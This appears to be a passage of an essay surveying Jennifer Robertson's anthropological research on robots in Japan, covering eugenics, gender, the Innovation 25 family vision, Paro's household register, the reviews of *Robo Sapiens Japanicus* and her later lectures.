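Robertson told Tamari that she was interested in robots partly because of the publicity that surrounded them in Japan. When Tamari asked how robotics was connected with her earlier work on eugenics, Robertson gave a second explanation. She was exploring "eugenic cybernetics", the use of robot technologies to enhance people's physical and cognitive abilities. She mentioned robot suits, which people wear to counteract the effects of ageing or to compensate for a disability.

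Both explanations fit the dates. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry ran a large humanoid robot project from 1998 to 2002, while Robertson was lecturing on Miss Nippon. The 2005 exposition in Aichi, where roboticists observed tens of thousands of visitors with their robots, took place between "Robots and Reproduction" and "Robot Revue". The publicity probably drew her attention to robots, and her earlier research probably shaped how she interpreted them. Her interest may also have begun in childhood. A review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* in *Asian Ethnology* mentions that, as a child in Japan, she was fascinated by the television robots Astro Boy and Gigantor.

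Robertson adopted the term late, after trying "third-wave eugenics" in 2006 and "cyborg eugenics" in 2008. But she had already connected eugenics with robots in her first robot lecture, so she did not invent the connection afterwards to make her career look coherent.

**What eugenics and robotics share**

Robertson's best example is HRP-4C, a female humanoid that a Japanese research institute unveiled in 2009. Its makers took the proportions from a database of young Japanese women's measurements and made the face from a composite photograph of five employees. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also pioneered composite photography, which he used to look for human types. HRP-4C is of average height but, according to the American Interest essay, about ten kilograms lighter than the average Japanese woman. An average had become an ideal, a familiar step in eugenics too. Robertson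 calls the machine a cyborg because she thinks the word applies equally to a robot with human features and a human with mechanical ones, which makes HRP-4C a sort of mirror image of her Miss Nippon.

The other similarity is in who is supposed to make up the nation. Robertson cites a ministry survey in which elderly Japanese ranked their own children first as carers, and robots ahead of foreigners. In her view, keeping foreigners out reinforces the myth that Japan is ethnically homogeneous, and robots make it easier to keep them out. She told Huang (2020), in *Jennifer Robertson on Roboticization in Japan*, that Japan used conscripted labour from Korea and China before and during the Second World War, and afterwards chose automation over guest workers. This history connects robots with her research on the empire without relying on the idea of enhancement.

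**Where the comparison strains**

Eugenicists wanted to change who would be born, whereas a robot suit helps someone already alive, whose children do not inherit the benefit. Robertson's definition of eugenic cybernetics does not include heredity, so it would seem to cover glasses too. Her own examples of what Americans already accept include hip replacements and laser eye surgery. The difference is somewhat smaller for the many Japanese eugenicists who held Lamarckian beliefs, because they also hoped to improve living bodies, though for the sake of future generations.

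Coercion is a more serious difference. Under a eugenics law that lasted from 1948 to 1996, Japanese doctors sterilised about 25,000 people, most without their consent, whereas people who dislike a robot suit can take it off. Robertson might answer that assistive devices can still impose an ideal body. She has lectured since 2014 on what she calls "cyborg able-ism", and in "Hegemonic Bipedalism" (2018) she criticised robotic exoskeletons for favouring bodies that walk on two legs. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns pressure on disabled people to look normal, while the 1948 law was meant to prevent some of them from being born.

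Her two arguments about the family are also hard to reconcile. Eugenicists cared about bloodlines, which a robot son or daughter would not have. Politika, an online encyclopedia, describes how the Meiji statesman Mori Arinori attacked the adoption of heirs because it went against the European practice of upholding true pedigree. Fukuzawa Yukichi, the best-known educator of the period, made similar criticisms. These reformers thus wanted to abolish the flexible household that might make room for a robot. A family could accept a robot and still object to a foreign daughter-in-law, but that would be an objection to foreigners and may have little to do with heredity.

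Robertson might not regard this as a fatal objection. She told White that she looks for "montage-like linkages" that lead to a new interpretation of events. Such a link can be illuminating even if no roboticist ever read a eugenicist, though it cannot show that one practice grew out of the other. In 2016, when she published *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, an article on robots and performance, the planned subtitle of her robot book was still "Robots, Eugenics, and Posthuman Aesthetics". She changed it to "Robots, Gender, Family, and the Japanese Nation" before the book came out.

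## Robots, gender and the Japanese family: the research since 2010

Robots are expensive to develop, so the people who build them depend on governments and companies for money. Robertson's main argument in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* is that robots therefore tend to reflect what those funders value, which in Japan has often been a conservative idea of the family. The book, officially dated 2018, came out in November 2017 and draws on about ten years of articles and lectures. According to Abaza's *Jennifer Robertson, 'Robo Sapiens Japanicus'*, Robertson started the research in 2006 and did much of the fieldwork in 2007 and 2008. She interviewed roboticists, officials, company managers and consumers, and observed robots in laboratories and at industrial exhibitions.

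In *Looking Ahead by Going Back* (2018), an essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson wrote that most robots were still prototypes, and that people encountered them mainly in laboratories, showrooms, shops and a few closely monitored nursing homes. She therefore saw few humanoids in ordinary homes. She also worried that a book about the newest models would soon be out of date. So she concentrated on the kind of family and nation that politicians and engineers expected robots to join.

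### Innovation 25 and the Inobe family

Shinzo Abe's government presented Innovation 25 in February 2007, during his first term as prime minister. It included an illustrated story, also published as a graphic book, about a day in the life of a fictional family in 2025. The family's name, Inobe, is short for *inobeshon*, the Japanese pronunciation of "innovation". Robertson calls the story a "fictional ethnography" because it describes an invented household much as an anthropologist describes a real one.

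The Inobes are an *ie*, a traditional Japanese household headed by a man, in which a married couple live with their children and parents. They own a humanoid housekeeper and many robotic appliances. The wife can keep her career by working from home, while the robots take over housework and much of the care of the children and grandparents. Robertson thinks officials also expected this help to make women more willing to marry and live with their in-laws.

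The robots change who does the chores, but the wife is still at home and the man is still head of the household. This is why Robertson thinks "Renovation 25" would have been a better title. Daniel Métraux, who reviewed the book for *Asian Ethnology* in 2019, considers this her core criticism. The approach somewhat resembles furusato-zukuri, in which officials also built new things to restore an old community.

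Robertson traces the old values partly to the war, and compares the Inobes with an earlier model family, the Yamatos. Leonardo's *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus* dates the Yamatos to the 1950s. This is probably a mistake, because a cartoon household of that name promoted the Imperial Rule Assistance Association, a wartime political organisation, from 1940. A family from the 1950s would be much weaker evidence of a link with wartime propaganda.

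Riyoko Shibe and Paul Tebble, reviewing the book for the Japan Society, highlight what Robertson calls the plan's "sexist logic". The government supported humanoid robots but neglected day-care centres, which would have let more mothers work outside the home. The criticism is fair to the 2007 plan but less fair to Abe's whole career, because from 2013 he campaigned to bring more women into paid work, under the slogan "womenomics". Felix Borthwick, the University of Tokyo reviewer, thinks Robertson invokes Abe too often as the embodiment of the state and so simplifies Japanese politics.

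The plan's funding is also unclear. Robertson wrote in The American Interest that it earmarked $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. *Hometown U* (2016), an Anchorage Daily News report of a talk she gave in Alaska, mentions $24 million for nursing and eldercare robots. These are probably different budgets, and neither figure shows what the government spent. After Abe returned to office in 2012, he renamed the plan Innovation Japan, without an end date, and later Society 5.0.

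### Robo-sexism

Robo-sexism is Robertson's word for building conventional gender roles into robots. She used it in the title of her article "Gendering Humanoid Robots: Robo-Sexism in Japan", which *Body & Society* published in June 2010 and which led to an interview on BBC Radio 4. Tamari quotes the article's claim that humanoid robots are "the vanguard of posthuman sexism".

Robertson explained to White that gender enters a humanoid's design through its job, which engineers decide first. Many human jobs are already associated with one gender, and most roboticists take it for granted that women look after the home while men earn money outside it, so they design a robot receptionist or housekeeper as female. Robertson adds that the vast majority of roboticists are men who have never taken a class in gender studies. She suggests that they copy what seems obvious to them, not that they set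 out to demean women.

The copying is easy to see in the robots' bodies. Robertson found that female robots usually had slender bodies, slim necks and rounded cheeks, with clothing or artificial skin over the machinery. Male robots had square heads, strong jaws and straight shoulders, and their makers more often left the machinery visible. She borrows the term "cultural genitals" from Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna, who used it for the outward signs from which people infer someone's sex. These are usually the only signs of sex a robot has. Borthwick thought this was the most provocative idea in the book.

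In *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, Robertson compares robots with the performers of Kabuki and of the Takarazuka Revue, which she has also researched. She argues that both draw attention to how artificial gender is, and that both end up reinforcing its division into two. In *Gendering (Humanoid) Robots*, a 2010 keynote lecture, she pointed out that human bodies of either sex can perform many kinds of femininity and masculinity, and asked whether the same was true of robot bodies. In practice, most humanoids have had only the gender their makers gave them, while an actor can learn another role.

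Users as well as designers contribute to the problem. Robertson mentions that owners give their Roombas names and genders. The literature review *Gender and Robots* (2022) reports that people tend to think of robots as male even when there are no intentional cues. In one experiment, only 1 per cent of the names that men and women gave a robot were female. An engineer who leaves out feminine features may therefore get a robot that most people call "he". This makes robo-sexism harder to blame on a few male engineers and harder to fix. Many other researchers now study the question. In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, Perugia and Lisy (2023) identified 553 papers relevant to their review of how researchers give humanoids a gender and how this affects people.

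### Retro-tech

Robertson calls advanced technology "retro-tech" when it is used to preserve or restore a traditional social order. Wenger (2021), in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, quotes her shorter definition, technology "in the service of traditionalism". The Inobes are the obvious example, but Robertson does not think retro-tech is only Japanese. An American team introduced Jibo in 2014 as "the first family robot", and a company called Sen.se later sold Mother, a small device shaped like a Russian doll that monitored a household. Advertisements for both showed well-off white families with a mother, a father and children.

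In 2003 Honda advertised its humanoid robot Asimo with an American family gathered around it. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Americans complained that robots would take jobs, and Honda switched to less domestic scenes.

Robertson's argument is weakest on how the funders' values get into the machines. The anthropologist James Wright spent three months at a Japanese national research institute with engineers running what he describes as the world's biggest care robot project. He told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that the engineers did not necessarily share the government's grand visions. They wanted to do engineering, and the project paid for it. Robertson could answer that engineers may build a female receptionist out of habit, without believing in the Inobe family. But in that case the government's ideology explains less than she suggests, and the evidence for robo-sexism is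 stronger than the evidence that state funding produced it.

### Paro's household register

Paro is a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby harp seal. It has white fur and many sensors, and it responds when people stroke it. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, began the research in 1993. AIST's undated page *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot* reports 4,000 Paros in more than 30 countries.

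In November 2010 Paro received a *koseki*, or household register, that listed Shibata as its father. Only Japanese nationals can have a koseki. A foreigner who marries into a Japanese family appears merely as an addition to the family's register. In "Human Rights vs. Robot Rights" (2014), Robertson contrasted Paro's welcome with the position of non-Japanese residents, especially *zainichi* Koreans, the people who came or were brought to Japan under colonial rule and their descendants. She put their number at about 900,000, of whom a third had become Japanese citizens. The rest are still legally foreigners, even if their families have lived in Japan for generations.

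Robertson inferred that robots might acquire civil status before some human beings did. At her talk in Alaska she said that the register confirmed "that robots have an avenue to citizenship", which seems too strong. The mayor of Nanto, the city where Paro is made, issued the register, not the national government, as Anchorage Daily News reported. A koseki records a nationality that someone already has, and Paro did not gain a vote or a right to own property. Japanese authorities have also given registers or residence permits to Astro Boy and to Doraemon, a cartoon cat, and nobody takes these as a change in the law. The newspaper also reported wrongly that the foreign-born cannot become citizens, as Robertson's own figure for naturalised Koreans shows.

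By 2018 Robertson was calling the register "gimmicky", but she still thought it showed that people's acceptance of a robot depends more on how they bond with it, which the *ie* shapes, than on the difference between human and machine. That conclusion is more reasonable, since an official could add a robot seal to a Japanese family and expect the public to be charmed.

The rest of the 2014 article has better evidence on human rights. Robertson cites the Liberal Democratic Party's draft constitution, which treated rights as something the state grants and called the household the "natural and basic unit of society". She also points out that Japan was short of care workers while its language examination kept out almost all the trained nurses and carers who came from the Philippines and Indonesia. Her argument would stand without the seal because these examples concern decisions about people.

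### Robot hype and the robots of 2026

Robertson has often warned that promotional videos oversell robots. In her 2018 essay she wrote that companies typically speed up their footage, sometimes by ten to thirty times, and edit it heavily to make the movements look smooth. She told White that Jibo's maker raised nearly $4 million from the public, then closed soon after *Time* magazine named the robot one of the best inventions of 2017.

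In October 2020 she told Huang that Americans should drop "Terminator scenarios", in which robots kill people or steal their jobs. Real robots were "rather clunky", she said, and the jobs they took were probably dangerous ones that people did not want. She thought the useful robots in Japanese homes were vacuum cleaners, rice cookers, toilets and bathtubs. She was talking about physical machines, two years before ChatGPT, so her remarks are not much of a guide to what AI software can do now or to its effect on office jobs.

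Her judgement of humanoids also needs updating, though less. In 2018 she could describe most consumer robots as one-off prototypes. A March 2026 Robohub article covered humanoid home robots already on the market, including one that the Norwegian-American company 1X had announced in 2025 as "consumer-ready". That does not mean such robots are common, however. The same month, Blair and colleagues presented a conference paper called "Where Are They? The Absence of Social Robots in Real-world Environments".

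Care robots have also met with difficulties. After his months with the engineers, Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried out Paro, the humanoid Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug. Staff rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the others, even though more than 80 per cent of them reported back pain. They wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move residents "like a piece of luggage". The robots also created work, since someone had to clean, store, update and move them. The home eventually adopted robotic vacuum cleaners. Naonori Kodate, reviewing Shawn Bender's *Feeling Machines* (2025), notes that most institutions and individuals cannot afford Paro, the robot dog Aibo or the HAL exoskeleton.

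The year 2025 has passed without households like the Inobes' becoming normal. Japan's fertility rate was 1.26 in 2022, slightly below the level that had worried the planners. Some Japanese people do live with robots as family members, but differently from the Inobes. Gray's *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (2026) describes owners of the LOVOT, a small robot designed purely for emotional connection. One older man in Tokyo told Gray that he could not imagine life without his. Since 2020, a volunteer scheme called Robot Friendly has given blue stickers to shops and cafes where people may bring their robots.

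Abe's planners wanted robots to relieve women of care work, but the LOVOT is a cute, needy robot that its owner looks after. Robertson was right that Japanese families could find a place for robots, and right to doubt that this would solve the problems the government had in mind.

### Reviews and later research

Most reviewers liked *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*. Mateja Kovacic (2018) thought the highlight was how it showed that revolutionary technologies do not guarantee a social revolution. The anthropologist Chigusa Yamaura recommended it on Five Books, where she called the vision of the future with these robots "almost nostalgic". Reviewers disagreed about how readable it is. Kovacic found it easy to read, and a *Social Science Japan* reviewer quoted by the publisher called the prose free of jargon. Métraux admired the research but found a good deal of robotics jargon and thought outsiders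 might struggle to follow some of the arguments.

Borthwick was the most critical. He was not surprised that government documents about robots contain the government's ideology, and he thought the more interesting link between innovation and reactionary politics was underdeveloped. He also wanted a central theory, though this is partly a matter of taste, since Robertson had said openly that she did not follow a fashionable one. His complaint about evidence is more serious, because he counted only two sustained pieces of ethnographic description, her trial of a robotic exoskeleton and her visit to Wabot House, a laboratory for human-robot coexistence. Readers of *Native and Newcomer*, which drew on two years in Kodaira, will probably notice the difference.

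The chapter on disability also divided reviewers. Robertson remembers seeing wounded veterans play music in the streets when she was a child, before the police removed them ahead of the 1964 Olympics. She argues against exoskeletons partly because they require a body with no missing limbs. Abaza found this material among the most thought-provoking in the book, and Shibe and Tebble called the chapter fantastic. Kovacic thought it slightly disconnected from the rest, and Wenger wanted more engagement with other scholars of disability and technology. Its link to the rest of the book seems clear enough to me, because engineers can build an idea of the normal body into their machines just as they build in an idea of the normal family.

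The same chapter includes her attack on the "uncanny valley", which she expanded and republished as *No Place for Robots* (2020). In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people feel a sudden eeriness when something that seemed human turns out to be artificial. He imagined a woman who shakes a hand and realises it is a prosthesis. Robertson replies that the woman would recover within seconds, because people quickly get used to bodies that look different. This is plausible, but it is a guess about an imaginary woman, and it concerns how long the feeling lasts rather than whether it occurs.

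Later researchers have used the book in contradictory ways. Gray credits Robertson with challenging the assumption that the Japanese naturally love robots. *Emotional Machines and Kawaii Technology*, a 2025 conference paper, cites her in its abstract for the statement that most Japanese people have a positive impression of robots. Robertson wrote in 2018 that she had tried not to feed the stereotype of a gadget-obsessed nation. But Shibe and Tebble complained that she generalises about "the Japanese" and how they see the world, so she is partly responsible for the second reading.

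Gray disagrees with Robertson and other critics mainly about method. She thinks they have treated what roboticists say about Japanese culture mainly as rhetoric to critique, while she prefers to treat it as a sincere commitment that guides what they build. She follows White, Robertson's interviewer, and his co-author Katsuno in taking engineers seriously when they say they feel that robots feel. This approach better explains why someone takes a LOVOT to a cafe, but it is probably less useful for answering Robertson's questions about who pays for the research and whom the resulting picture of Japan leaves out.

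### Lectures and recent work

Robertson has continued this research since retiring, with more attention to AI and surveillance. In February 2023 she gave a lecture on emotional robots for Tokyo College, *Affective (Kansei) Robotics in Japan*. Engineers have to greatly simplify gender and emotion to turn them into algorithms, and she argued that they fall back on stereotypes in doing so. This argument extends the concept of robo-sexism from a robot's body to its software. In her view, AI is useful for recognising patterns but can also reproduce its designers' social biases.

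In November 2023 she spoke on what she calls "securitainment", the merging of surveillance with entertainment. Cameras cover almost all of Tokyo. Tokyo College's *SECURITAINMENT* (2023) describes her interest in how surveillance has become "a way of seeing" that also affects how people expect others to see them. She had been working on a related article about identity, surveillance and Aibo, a robot pet that has to collect information about its owner to recognise them.

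A year later, in her Tokyo College lecture *50 Ways to Kill a Robot* (2024), she discussed how robots come to an end in Japan and the United States and what people do with them afterwards. The cover of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* had already shown discarded Wakamaru robots in a cage at Osaka University, waiting for recycling, and she had published a chapter on robot funerals in 2018. Some Buddhist temples have held these funerals, but she told Huang that they tended to be one-off events because they were expensive and difficult to organise.

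Tokyo College also lists a new project on the technologies of childbirth in Japan from the 1920s to the 2020s. Two translations of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* have been announced, but as of December 2026 neither seems to have appeared. The University of Michigan, on its robotics page about the book, announced a Japanese edition from Shueisha in 2018, and Tokyo College announced a Korean one from Nulmin Books for the spring of 2023.
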